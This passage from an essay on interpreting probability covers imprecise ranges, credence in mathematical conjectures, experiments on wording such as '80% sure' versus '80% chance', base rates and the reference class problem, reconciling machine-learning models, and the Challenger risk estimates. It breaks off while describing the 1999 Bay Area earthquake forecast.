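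Ranges of probabilities let people admit ignorance without choosing between length, area and volume. But starting with a range of 0 to 1 can make learning impossible. Suppose the range comes from a set containing every beta distribution. After 70 successes in 100 trials, Ana's Beta(1, 1) gives 0.70 for the next trial. A distribution that began with a billion imaginary failures and one imaginary success still gives almost 0, and one that began with those counts reversed still gives almost 1. No number of trials would narrow the range.

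You can fix this by excluding distributions that respond too slowly to evidence. If you allow only those whose two parameters add up to 10, the range still starts at 0 to 1, but after 70 successes in 100 it narrows to between 0.64 and 0.73. After 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses it is 0.4995 to 0.5005. But the choice of 10 is arbitrary. If the parameters added up to 100, the range after 70 successes in 100 would be 0.35 to 0.85, so you still have to choose exact boundaries in place of an exact starting point.

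The main objection to using a range of probabilities is that it seems to permit bad decisions. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, someone offers you two bets on a proposition, one after the other. The first costs you $10 if the proposition is true and pays you $15 if it is false. The second reverses these outcomes, so taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single probability should accept at least one bet, because the first is favourable below 0.6 and the second above 0.4. But if your range is 0.1 to 0.8, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so refusing both seems acceptable, even though you give up a certain $5.

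A defender of ranges can add a rule that forbids refusing both bets, but then needs to explain why refusing the first should affect the value of the second. The objection is strong against using ranges to make decisions but weaker against using them in reports, where a range can show how much the figure depends on the forecaster's assumptions.

### Mathematical conjectures

Evidence is harder to define in mathematics, because the axioms already imply every theorem. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and states that infinitely many solutions of a certain equation all lie on one line. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which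 a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The hypothesis was true before anyone proved it, but a credence below 1 seemed reasonable. Computers had checked more than ten trillion of the solutions and found every one on the line, but the Mertens conjecture, another claim about whole numbers, had also passed every check before Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985.

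The ordinary axioms of probability don't allow for this kind of uncertainty, just as they don't for Le Cam's digit of π. They give every logical truth a probability of 1, so even in 1859 the Riemann hypothesis had a probability of 1 given the axioms of mathematics.

The axioms also prevent the computer checks from counting as evidence. Swanson describes a pattern of reasoning that the mathematician George Polya considered fundamental: if A implies B, and B turns out to be true, A becomes more plausible. In symbols, P(A | B) = P(A)/P(B). If a scientific theory has a probability of 0.5 and implies a prediction with a probability of 0.8, a successful prediction raises the theory's probability to 0.625. But "the first ten trillion solutions lie on the line" is a mathematical truth, so its probability was already 1, and dividing by 1 leaves the probability of the hypothesis unchanged.

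Norton notes that a person could consistently be ignorant even of logical truths, but he sets this case aside because people can in principle know them without outside evidence. That does little to help a mathematician decide which conjecture to work on. A better response is to judge credences against what people have worked out so far, as well as against their axioms and data. By that standard, a mathematician could reasonably have given the Riemann hypothesis a 95% probability in October 2026, but probably not 1%. Someone who still gave it 95% after studying the certification would need a reason to doubt the checking. There is no generally accepted rule for how much confidence a given amount of calculation warrants, so it would be hard to defend 95% over 90%.

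## What speakers and listeners take probability statements to mean

In 1982 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky suggested that whether people would say "the probability is" or "my probability is" indicates where they think the uncertainty comes from. They supported this only with intuitions. Later researchers have tested it experimentally, mostly on students and paid online participants.

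### "80% sure" and "an 80% chance"

Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, proposed that people use "sure", "confident" and "certain" mainly for epistemic uncertainty, and "chance", "likely" and "probability" mainly for aleatory uncertainty. For example, "I'm 75% sure the Amazon is longer than the Nile" and "I think there's a 75% chance of at least one head in two tosses" both sound natural, but swapping the phrases makes them sound slightly odd.

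The researchers first collected 965 statements of uncertainty from the New York Times of 2008 and 2009. Speakers used "chance" words in 71% of statements about the future and about 45% of those about the past or present. They used them in 94% of predictions based on calculation or logic, and in 51% of those based on intuition or with no stated source.

In the next study, 154 students in California chose between "I am __% sure" and "I think there is a __% chance" for ten events each. They chose each phrase about half the time. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of how knowable an event seemed raised the share of "sure" answers by only about three percentage points. The "sure" answers averaged 75% and the "chance" answers 53%, so a speaker who says "sure" may simply think the event is likely.

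Listeners noticed the difference when the researchers drew their attention to it. In one example, Colin is "70% sure" he will win a poker tournament and Shane thinks there is "a 70% chance" that he will. Students had to say which man was thinking about his own skill and which about the skill of all the players. In the main analysis, 105 students matched an average of 7.8 out of ten such items as predicted, compared with the five expected from guessing. But the speakers differed only in their wording, and listeners rarely hear such a direct contrast in ordinary life.

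A further experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked 299 students whether a friend, Tom, had worn a cap the day before, and varied how often Tom wore caps and how clearly the students were to imagine remembering him in one that day. The average answers were about the same for "% sure" and "% chance", but the memory affected the "sure" answers more, and Tom's habits affected the "chance" answers more. By Lewis's standard, the chance that Tom had worn a cap was already 0 or 1, because the day was over. The students still gave figures in between, which suggests that in everyday speech "chance" often indicates evidence about frequencies, even for past events.

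### Fact or opinion

In *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, Fox and Ülkümen (2017) asked 192 online participants to rate eight sentences about rain the next day. A rating of 1 meant that the sentence reflected the speaker's own opinion, and 4 meant that it reflected "objective facts, computation, and/or consensus".

| Opening of the sentence | Average rating |
|---|---|
| I'd say there is an 80% chance | 1.81 |
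| I think there is an 80% probability | 2.01 |
| I am 80% sure | 2.08 |
| I am 80% certain | 2.22 |
| It is 80% sure | 2.89 |
| There is an 80% chance | 3.01 |
| It is 80% certain | 3.04 |
| There is an 80% probability | 3.12 |

Starting a statement with "I" lowered its rating by about a point, while the choice between "sure" and "chance" words made no reliable difference overall. Part of the drop might occur because, as critics pointed out, "I think there is an 80% probability" expresses uncertainty twice. This repetition can't explain all of it, because the ratings for "I am 80% certain" and "It is 80% certain" differ by 0.82, and neither statement has an extra hedge.

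People therefore seem to hear a plain "there is an 80% chance" as closer to a statement of fact than to an opinion. This counts against the view that they hear it as a report of the speaker's credence. But it doesn't show whether they take the fact to be about chance or about evidential probability, because the top of the scale grouped facts, computation and consensus.

Even a forecast that begins with "I am certain" can sound like a claim about the weather. In *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"*, Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota (2017) asked 212 online participants how far two television forecasters disagreed about rain. The average rating on a five-point scale was 3.70 when both forecasts used "I am" and 3.64 when both used "It is". If "I am certain" only described the speaker, the two "I am" forecasts would be compatible. The result fits the expressivist idea that such sentences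 can express confidence without reporting it, although participants may have been rating how different the forecasters' opinions were rather than whether their statements conflicted.

### "There is a 60% probability, but I am 70% certain"

A 2016 paper by the psychologists Erik Løhre and Karl Halvor Teigen found that people give higher numbers after "I am" than after "it is" for the same event (summarised in Teigen 2022, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*). For instance, they might say "I am 70% certain" that someone will win a race, but "it is 60% certain". Listeners seem to correct for this. Juanchich and colleagues report that Løhre and Teigen's participants wanted a probability of at least 60% before advising a patient to take a new treatment, but about 69% if the speaker used the "I" form.

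If a speaker says that a runner has a 60% chance of winning but is "70% certain" that the runner will win, the two numbers are hard to read as probabilities of the same event. Only one of them can be the price the speaker would name for a ticket that pays £1 if the runner wins. If the speaker knows that the chance is 60% and has no better information, the Principal Principle requires a credence of 60%. Someone who had watched the runner train might reasonably say 70%, but that wouldn't explain why people so consistently give a higher number for certainty than for chance. "70% certain" may often measure something else, such as how strongly the speaker favours this runner over the others.

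Løhre and Teigen often varied other words along with the pronoun, so Juanchich and colleagues varied the pronoun alone. They asked 131 students at a Norwegian university to choose between "I am" and "It is" for various statements. The students chose "I am" 88% of the time for known facts, such as whether Toulouse is in France, and 64% of the time for predictable events. They chose it only 37% of the time for questions nobody can yet settle, such as whether there is life on other planets. This supports Kahneman and Tversky's idea that "I" indicates a gap in the speaker's knowledge.

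For a die roll, however, about 61% of the online participants chose "I am" for an outcome with a probability of 83%, compared with 40% for an outcome with a probability of 50%. Both outcomes depend on the same roll, so people can't be choosing pronouns only to mark where the uncertainty comes from. In conversations, they also tended to copy the other speaker's pronoun.

### A 30% chance of rain

Listeners may not know what the percentage in a weather forecast refers to. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues surveyed 750 people in public places in five cities in autumn 2002. Respondents chose the best and worst of three interpretations: that it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow.

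About two-thirds of the 103 people in New York chose "days". Between a fifth and a third did so in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, where "time" was the most common choice and people most often called "days" the worst answer. The "time" and "region" answers both imply that it will definitely rain. New Yorkers had seen rain probabilities in the media since 1965, longer than anyone else in the survey, but among the other four cities, longer exposure was not linked to better understanding.

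Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend that forecasters always name the class of cases they are counting. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of sexual problems, meaning that three to five patients in ten would have them. Many patients thought the figure meant that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

The survey probably exaggerates how badly people misunderstand rain forecasts, because none of the three options described the probability of a single event. Respondents who used their own words often just said there was "a 3 in 10 chance" of rain tomorrow. Experts also use single-event definitions. The US National Weather Service defines its figure as the likelihood of measurable rain at any given point in the forecast area. The meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler explained 30% as meaning that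 the forecaster is indifferent between $3 for certain and $10 if it rains. This is close to how Ramsey and de Finetti measured credence. The "days" answer describes how people check forecasts afterwards, but it is not the only correct account of what a forecast means.

Murphy and colleagues had offered single-event options in a 1980 survey of 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, most of them college students. There, 39% chose the official answer, rain at any one point, and 56% chose rain somewhere in the area. Only 3% chose the "time" answer and 3% the "area" answer. Most respondents therefore understood the forecast as a probability, but of the wrong event. The probabilities of the two events can differ greatly. If showers are certain to wet 30% of an area and nobody can tell which part, rain has a 30% probability at each point and a 100% probability somewhere in the area.

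Later work also found confusion. Begley, in *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy*, reports that the psychologist Susan Joslyn, whose team questioned 450 college students, said only about half the population knows what such a forecast means. But LeClerc, in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites research suggesting that non-experts can use weather probabilities effectively in decisions. The answers in the five cities are consistent with this. On average, people who chose "days" would take an umbrella at a 56% probability of rain, compared with 54% for "time" and 51% for "region".

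### Judging forecasters after the event

Wording also affects who people think was right once they know the outcome. In a lecture, Teigen (2025) recalled an early study in which one oil forecaster called a price rise "possible" and another called it "not quite certain". People thought the first forecaster was giving the lower probability, but when Teigen asked others to imagine that the price had risen, two-thirds said the first had been more right. Teigen's explanation is that "possible" draws attention to reasons why something might happen, and "not quite certain" to reasons why it might not.

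The second forecaster would instead do better under a scoring rule. If "possible" meant 40% and "not quite certain" meant 70%, the Brier penalty would be 0.72 for the first forecaster and 0.18 for the second.

Speakers who say "sure" may also get more credit and blame. In unpublished work that Ülkümen and colleagues describe, participants thought an executive who was "70% sure" that sales would rise was more likely to be promoted if right, and fired if wrong, than one who believed there was "a 70% chance". Juanchich and colleagues found no such effect when they changed "I am almost certain" to "It is almost certain" in a football prediction. Their experiment varied a different part of the sentence and had only 81 participants, so it doesn't contradict the first result, but neither is strong evidence.

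Løhre and Teigen (2023) propose that people may view a decision-maker's uncertainty more negatively when it is internal, meaning it signals a lack of knowledge or a low degree of belief. If so, leaders have a reason to present their uncertainty as a feature of the world. Company executives may already do something similar. Ülkümen and colleagues mention an unpublished analysis of earnings calls at more than 1,000 American companies, which found that words such as "chance" and "probability" were more common when earnings fell short of analysts' forecasts.

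### What usage can settle

These experiments suggest that ordinary speakers have more than one concept of probability, as Carnap thought. *Beyond Toulmin vs. Carnap on 'Probability'* reaches a similar conclusion about how people relate probability statements to the evidence behind them, but finds that the division doesn't match Carnap's. The data also can't show whether people's more objective concept is a frequency or something else, such as Laplace's ratio of equally possible cases.

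How people use a word is good evidence of what would make their statements true, but people can mean something by a word even if nothing in the world fits it. De Finetti could accept that most people use "chance" for a tendency in things, and reply that there are no such tendencies. Conversely, if everyone used "chance" only for their own confidence, radium atoms might still have chances of decaying. A survey of speakers can't replace physics and the arguments about chance in finding out whether they do.

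### Likelihood and confidence scales

Some organisations prescribe their own meanings for probability words. The Actuary's *Communicating Uncertainty* describes an early scale that the analyst Sherman Kent drew up for the CIA in 1964, on which "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12 points. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the US intelligence agencies now use these scales:

| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
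|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

American intelligence analysts call an event with a 60% probability "likely", while the IPCC calls it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Teigen notes that researchers who test such scales often find large gaps between the official meanings and what readers understand.

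Both organisations also rate confidence, which is roughly what Keynes called the weight of evidence. The IPCC has five levels, from very low to very high, based on the quality and amount of evidence and how far experts agree. It tells its authors not to treat these levels as probabilities. In its 2021 report, it said with high confidence that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would "likely" lead to between 2.5°C and 4°C of warming in the long run. "Likely" means that this range has a probability of at least 66%, and "high confidence" describes the support for the finding.

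American intelligence analysts rate their confidence in a judgment as high, moderate or low, depending mainly on the quality of the sources and reasoning. A 2015 directive forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Someone who read "we have low confidence that an attack is likely" might lower the probability from 70% to 50%, when the analyst meant that 70% was the best estimate but that new information could easily change it. This misreading is easy to make because in ordinary speech "I'm 70% confident" states a probability.

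### The Abbottabad estimates

In the spring of 2011, CIA analysts suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. According to the journalist Mark Bowden's account of the raid, the leader of the CIA team put the probability at 95%, and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. The lowest estimate from a separate group that reviewed the evidence was 40%. President Barack Obama told them it was a coin toss. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) quotes him later calling it "a 55/45 situation".

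These figures were credences, or judgements about what the evidence supported. They could not be chances, because bin Laden was either in the compound or not. Morell told Obama that the analysts had the same information but trusted it to different degrees. Morell had seen the CIA wrongly conclude that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and he thought the circumstantial case for those weapons had been stronger than the case for bin Laden's presence.

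The failure in Iraq was a good reason to lower the probability, since it showed that evidence of this kind could mislead. Having little evidence is not in itself a reason to move towards 50%. Suppose one official thinks the evidence makes bin Laden's presence 80% probable, but reports 60% because there is so little of it. Another official has plenty of evidence and thinks it supports 60%. Obama would hear the same number from both, but the first official's real estimate is a stronger reason to raid at once, and is also more likely to change with further surveillance.

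The simple average of the officials' estimates of 95%, 60% and 40% is 65%. Obama may have had his own reasons to go lower, but their disagreement alone did not justify treating the question as a coin toss.

American forces found bin Laden in the compound and killed him. This outcome favours the 95% estimate over the 40% one by a ratio of about 2.4 to one, which is far too little to show who judged the evidence best.

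## Support from counted cases: base rates and reference classes

An insurer judging whether a customer will die within a year has the records of thousands of earlier customers. The share of them who died within a year is a base rate, and the customers counted are the reference class. The CIA's analysts were worse placed, because they had no list of similar compounds from which to count how often the suspected occupant was there.

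### From a count to a forecast

Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, asks what "the risk" is that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. With some invented figures, an insurer could answer in four steps:

1. Choose a class. Sam is 60, so the insurer looks up men of 60.
2. Count. Of 10,000 such men in the records, 100 died within a year, or 1%.
3. Assume that Sam resembles the rest. The forecast for him is then 1%.
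4. Adjust for known differences. Sam smokes, and 40 of the 2,000 smokers in the records died, or 2%. Death rates at his age have since fallen by a tenth, so the insurer settles on 1.8%.

Only the count is a matter of record, and even a correct count of deaths among 2,000 smokers depends partly on luck. If each smoker had the same chance of dying, independent of the others, 40 deaths would be consistent with any chance between about 1.4% and 2.7%.

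The assumption that Sam resembles the rest has some mathematical support. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, adapts a 1947 argument by the philosopher Donald Williams, which starts from the fact that most large samples resemble the population they come from. For example, in a population of any size, at most about 1.3% of the possible samples of 1,000 people have a death rate more than five percentage points away from the population's rate. But the insurer's records are not a random sample of all men of 60, past and future. They cover only past men, and a new disease or drug could change the death rate. Höltgen accepts that the argument applies only where there is reason to think the sample is unbiased.

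### Rates and probabilities

Stark objects to treating a rate as a probability at all. He asks two questions about a group of 100 people that includes you. If one of them will die next year, what is the chance that it is you? If one of them is named Philip, what is the chance that it is you? The rate is 1% in both cases, but most people would answer "1%" to the question about death and call the question about Philip silly.

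According to Stark, a probability comes from how the person is selected, which we can't learn from a rate alone. If the group draws lots to decide who dies, your probability is 1%. If a gunman will shoot the tallest person, nothing is random, and you either are the tallest or are not. When trials are random and all have the same chance of success, the observed rate is an unbiased estimate of that chance. To work out how far off it might be, you also need to know whether the trials are independent. Stark makes the same complaint about earthquake rates, and quotes the hydrologist Vít Klemeš, who called equating past frequencies with present probabilities "the greatest plague" of statistical hydrology.

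A credence theorist may reply that a rate can guide your confidence without any random mechanism. Suppose you know that the gunman will shoot the tallest of the 100 people, but you don't know how tall anyone is, including yourself. You have no reason to distinguish between them, so your credences should be equal, and since they must add up to 1, each is 1%. The question about Philip sounds silly only because you know your own name. A stranger with a list of 100 numbered men, one of them called Philip, could sensibly give each number 1%.

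The technical condition here is exchangeability, which Dawid points out is much weaker than the frequentist's requirement that the cases be identical in every relevant respect. An examiner may know that students differ in ability and still treat their results as exchangeable, as long as she can't tell which students are more able. If 30% of them fail, 30% is then a reasonable credence that a student called Karl will fail. If she learns that Karl is unusually bright, the failure rate is still 30%, but that is no longer a reasonable credence that he will fail.

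This answers Stark's objection for credences but not for chances. It also means that a count alone never supports a forecast. Anyone can check the records to see whether 2% of the smokers died, but the claim that Sam has a 2% risk also depends on whether the forecaster knows anything that sets Sam apart from the other smokers.

### Counting an event that has not happened

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The rate over those 81 years is zero, but nobody should conclude that the probability for next year is zero. Laplace proposed a rule that avoids this result. After s occurrences in n trials, the probability of an occurrence on the next trial is

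(s + 1)/(n + 2).

An urn that Dawid describes for another purpose shows where the extra numbers come from. The urn starts with one red ball and one green ball. Each time someone draws a ball at random, they put it back and add another of the same colour. A red draw stands for a year with nuclear use, and a green draw for a year without it. After 81 green draws, the urn holds one red ball and 82 green ones, so the probability that the next draw is red is 1/83, or 1.2%. The draws are exchangeable, and their probabilities match the credences of Ana, who spread her starting weights evenly over every possible chance.

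Other methods give different figures for the same record:

| Method | Figure for one year | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/83 = 1.2% | The years are exchangeable, and every yearly chance from 0 to 1 was equally probable before the count |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.5/82 = 0.6% | The years are exchangeable, and the starting weights follow Beta(½, ½), which favours chances near 0 and 1 |
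| 95% upper bound | 1 − 0.05<sup>1/81</sup> = 3.6% | The years are independent and all have the same chance, with no starting weights |

The statistician Harold Jeffreys derived his starting weights from a rule that gives equivalent answers whether the scale is chances, odds or something else, so the rule avoids the cube factory problem.

The upper bound, 3.6%, is the chance per year that would give 81 years in a row without nuclear use a probability of 5%, if the chance were the same every year. Any higher chance would make that probability lower. The bound is not an estimate of the chance, and it does not mean that the chance has a 95% probability of being below 3.6%. Giving probabilities to the possible chances requires starting weights.

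The record is good evidence against high annual probabilities. If the probability of nuclear use were 10% a year, the chance of 81 years without it would be about 1 in 5,000. But that chance is 44% at 1% a year and 92% at 0.1% a year, so the record favours 0.1% over 1% by only about two to one. The gap between Laplace's 1.2% and Jeffreys's 0.6% comes entirely from the starting weights, and it matters more over longer periods. The probability of nuclear use in the next 81 years is 50% with Laplace's weights and 29% with Jeffreys's.

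Stark argues that even weights, like any other choice of distribution, add information that nobody has. At the start we know only that the chance is between 0 and 1, and infinitely many distributions are compatible with that. Even weights are also hard to believe in this case. Someone who had adopted Laplace's rule in August 1945 would have given a 50% probability to nuclear use within a year, and only 1 in 82 to the 81 years without nuclear use that followed.

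The choice of years matters as much as the choice of weights. If the count starts a year earlier, to include the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, it contains one year with nuclear use in 82, and Laplace's rule gives 2/84, or 2.4%. All these figures also depend on treating 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, as exchangeable with quieter years. A forecaster who knows that two nuclear powers are close to war has good reason not to use any of these figures.

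### The reference class problem

Venn saw that every person and every event belongs to countless classes, which can have very different rates. He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). These two rates are not enough to decide whether John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, should move there. If English consumptives make up less than a tenth of English people and less than a tenth of consumptives, Madeira could help all of them or harm all of them, and both rates would still be correct.

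Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This would settle John Smith's case if someone had counted enough English consumptives, but usually nobody has. Suppose only 12 men in the insurer's records match Sam in age, smoking, weight, blood pressure and occupation, and none of them died. The death rate in that class is zero, but the calculation used for nuclear weapons gives an upper bound of 22%. Reichenbach's rule sets no minimum number of men for reliable statistics. It also gives no way to choose between "English" and "consumptive", since neither class contains the other.

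Doctors routinely face the reference class problem. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reports that valid methods can give the same patient very different risks. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87% because she carried a faulty gene. Höltgen presumes that this was the rate among women with that faulty gene. Doctors who also considered her age or family medical history might have given a different figure.

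Dawid finds no clear reason to expect the rate to settle on a limit as we add more details about Sam, and little evidence that it would. He calls such a limit "deep" risk, and we might hope that it would be Sam's true risk. Evidence for a limit would be hard to get, because the matching group shrinks until it contains only Sam. More detail can change even casino odds. In the 1960s the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon used their own device to predict roulette results better than the usual equal probabilities do.

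Hájek (2007) argued that every theory of probability has a version of the reference class problem. Frequentists have to choose a class, and propensity theorists have to say which features define a set-up. Laplace's definition makes the probability depend on how we list the equally possible cases. Bayesians face a similar problem when they choose their starting credences, as Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) note in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*. In Hájek's view, a theory as permissive as de Finetti's avoids the problem only by offering no guidance.

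Choosing a reference class is a more serious problem for frequentists than for people who believe in single-case propensities. Frequentists cannot assign a probability to a case until someone has chosen the class, whereas believers in propensities think the case already has a probability, so for them the choice is only a problem about evidence.

Hájek concluded that conditional probabilities are the basic kind. On this view, there may be a probability that John Smith will live to 61 only given some description of him, such as that he is a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. Höltgen replies that even this doesn't determine a single figure, because two mortality tables can give different rates for the same description.

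Höltgen writes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". He argues that every probability comes from a method that simplifies a situation and then turns the simplified description into a number, and that people should choose the method that correctly predicts how many events will occur in the groups they care about. The insurer can forecast a 1% probability of death for all 10,000 men, or 2% for the 2,000 smokers and 0.75% for the 8,000 others. Both methods predict 100 deaths, but only the second correctly predicts 40 among the smokers, so an insurer that charges smokers more should use it.

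This is a good answer for an insurer with thousands of customers, but Sam wants to know about one death. Höltgen concedes that a person who makes only a few serious decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, can't expect the forecasts to match the outcomes across so few cases.

### Reconciling models that disagree

Machine learning has made the problem more pressing, because programmers can easily produce two models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about many individuals. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein show how to use the disagreement as evidence.

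Suppose Ana and Ben each have a model that estimates a patient's chance of returning to hospital within a year. They apply their models to 10,000 patients whose records neither used to build a model, and their forecasts differ by more than ten percentage points for 2,000 of them. Ana's forecast is higher for 1,200 of these patients, for whom her forecasts average 30% and Ben's average 19%. Neither can check a forecast for one patient, but they can count how many of the 1,200 return. Because the averages are 11 points apart, the observed rate must be at least 5.5 points away from one of them.

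If 240 patients return, the rate is 20%. Ben's average is only a point away, but Ana's is ten points too high, far more than chance would explain in a group this size. She can subtract ten points from each of her 1,200 forecasts. Roth and colleagues prove that this kind of correction lowers the model's average squared error by the group's share of the population times the square of the gap, here 0.12 × 0.10² = 0.0012. Ana and Ben then look for remaining disagreements and repeat the process. Each correction reduces one model's error by at least a minimum amount, and errors can't fall below zero, so the process has to end, and by then the models nearly agree about almost everyone.

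Ana and Ben don't have to choose a reference class in advance, because their disagreement determines one. Roth and colleagues also show that the corrected models give similar averages for any other class that is large enough. This removes much of the practical difficulty, provided both accept the data as a fair sample of the patients whose outcomes they want to forecast. If Ana thinks last year's patients are a poor guide to this year's, counting cases won't settle their argument.

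A probability taken from counted cases will agree with the records but may still be false. Suppose that in one world, rain has a 50% chance every day. In another, God chose half the days at random in advance, and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. No one could use records of rain to tell which world they were in. In the second world, a forecaster who says 50% every day is wrong every day, although no one who knew only the dates could do better.

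Reconciled models may also still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues give the example of Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom two such models disagree. They suggest giving these cases to a panel of experts or using the forecast more favourable to the person, which is practical because there are so few of them. More data can shrink the disputed group, but in their general guarantee, halving it takes roughly eight times as much data.

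In practice the process finishes much faster than the theory guarantees. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,517 runs on pairs of models for tasks such as predicting income and criminal reoffending. The models in each pair had similar accuracy but differed by more than 20 points for at least 5% of people. Every run finished within seven rounds, whereas the theoretical limit averaged about 2,800, and nearly every run removed all of these disagreements. But when the researchers combined several models in turn, the order affected the result. The final squared error on one set of income data was 0.155 in one order and 0.146 in another. Two teams could therefore start with the same models, each reach agreement, and end up with different forecasts, though they could then reconcile those too.

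Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, replace the search for true individual probabilities with a test. In their example, a medical board audits a program that predicts whether cancer patients will survive for five years. The board sees patients' files with either the real outcomes or outcomes simulated from the program's probabilities. The program passes if the board's checks give almost the same results in both cases. The test is harder to pass if the board can also see the program's forecasts, ask it about other patients, or read its code.

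Suppose that half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible calculation can tell which are which. A program that gives everyone 50% would pass, because nobody could distinguish its simulated outcomes from the real ones. No patient's chance is actually 50%, yet 50% is the best forecast that anyone with limited computing power can make. It resembles a credence of one in ten that a distant digit of π is 7. Dwork and colleagues therefore define a program's success relative to a set of possible checks, and people have to choose that set, as they choose a reference class. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) continues this line of work and concludes that machine learning needs new definitions of calibration.

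### When counts refute a stated probability

A large enough count can show that a stated probability is wrong even when it can't show which figure is right. The mathematician Persi Diaconis and two colleagues made the 51% estimate mentioned earlier, for coins landing on the side they started on, in 2007. They reasoned that most people make a coin wobble, so it spends slightly more of its flight with its starting side up.

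*Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 coin tosses by 48 people, who filmed themselves. The coins landed on the side they started on 178,079 times, or 50.8%. If the chance were exactly one half and the tosses independent, the expected number would be about 175,379, with a standard deviation of 296. The actual count is more than nine standard deviations higher.

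The same tosses produced 175,421 heads, almost exactly half. "The chance of heads is 50%" therefore fits the class of all tosses, but not the class of tosses that began with heads facing up. The share of tosses that landed on the side they started on varied between people, from 48.7% to 60.1%, and the same-side effect seemed to fade with practice. When Bartoš and colleagues allowed for differences between people, their overall estimate rose to 51.0%, as Diaconis had predicted. The tossers knew what the experiment was testing, so some could have influenced the results, but the researchers think this is unlikely.

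A much shorter record can refute a probability that is badly wrong. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the Space Shuttle Challenger, found that NASA's managers put the probability of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Feynman noted that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

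Feynman compared both figures with a base rate. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected to the reference class because those rockets had carried no crew. Engineers do have reason to take more care when there is a crew, but Feynman had allowed for that, and it doesn't justify expecting a rate thousands of times lower.

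Challenger was lost on the shuttle's 25th flight. The probability of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% at 1 in 100, but only 0.025% at 1 in 100,000, so that loss alone favoured the engineers by almost 900 to one. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and retired the fleet in 2011 after 135 flights. The probability of two or more losses in 135 flights is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>135</sup> − 135p(1 − p)<sup>134</sup>,

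where p is the probability of a loss on each flight. This is about 0.39 if p is 1 in 100, and about one in a million if p is 1 in 100,000. Someone who had started out a thousand times more confident in the managers' figure should have ended up over 400 times more confident in the engineers'.

The calculation treats the flights as independent and equally risky. They were not, because NASA redesigned the faulty booster joints after Challenger. But varying the risk doesn't make the managers' estimate more plausible. As long as the flights are independent and the average risk is 1 in 100,000, two or more losses are most probable when every flight is equally risky.

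However, the count can't show that the engineers' figure was exactly right. The probability of exactly two losses is 24% if the loss rate is 1 in 100 and 25% if it is 1 in 50, so the shuttle's whole history provides almost no evidence for choosing between those rates.

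## Support from models: earthquakes, asteroid orbits and weather

NASA flew the shuttle 135 times, which was enough to rule out the managers' figure. Forecasters with far fewer cases need a model, a set of assumptions about how something works that lets them calculate a probability. Only four major earthquakes struck the San Francisco Bay region between 1838 and 1999, but geologists know a good deal about its faults. A working group led by the US Geological Survey (USGS) used this knowledge in *Earthquake Probabilities in the San Francisco Bay Region* (1999), which put the probability of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more before 2030 at 0.7 ± 0.1.

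### The Bay Area estimate

Past earthquake rates alone gave no clear answer. The group estimated that earthquakes this large occurred at a rate of 0.060 a year from 1850 to 1905, but 0.016 a year from 1990 to 1998. If they occur at random at a constant rate r, the probability of at least one in 30 years is 1 − e<sup>−30r</sup>, which is 83% at the earlier rate and 38% at the later one. One explanation for the difference is that the 1906 San Francisco earthquake relieved stress on faults across the region, which would make neither period typical.

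The group therefore built up its estimate from the faults themselves:

1. Divide the faults. The group split seven fault systems into 19 segments and listed the ways in which neighbouring segments might break together.
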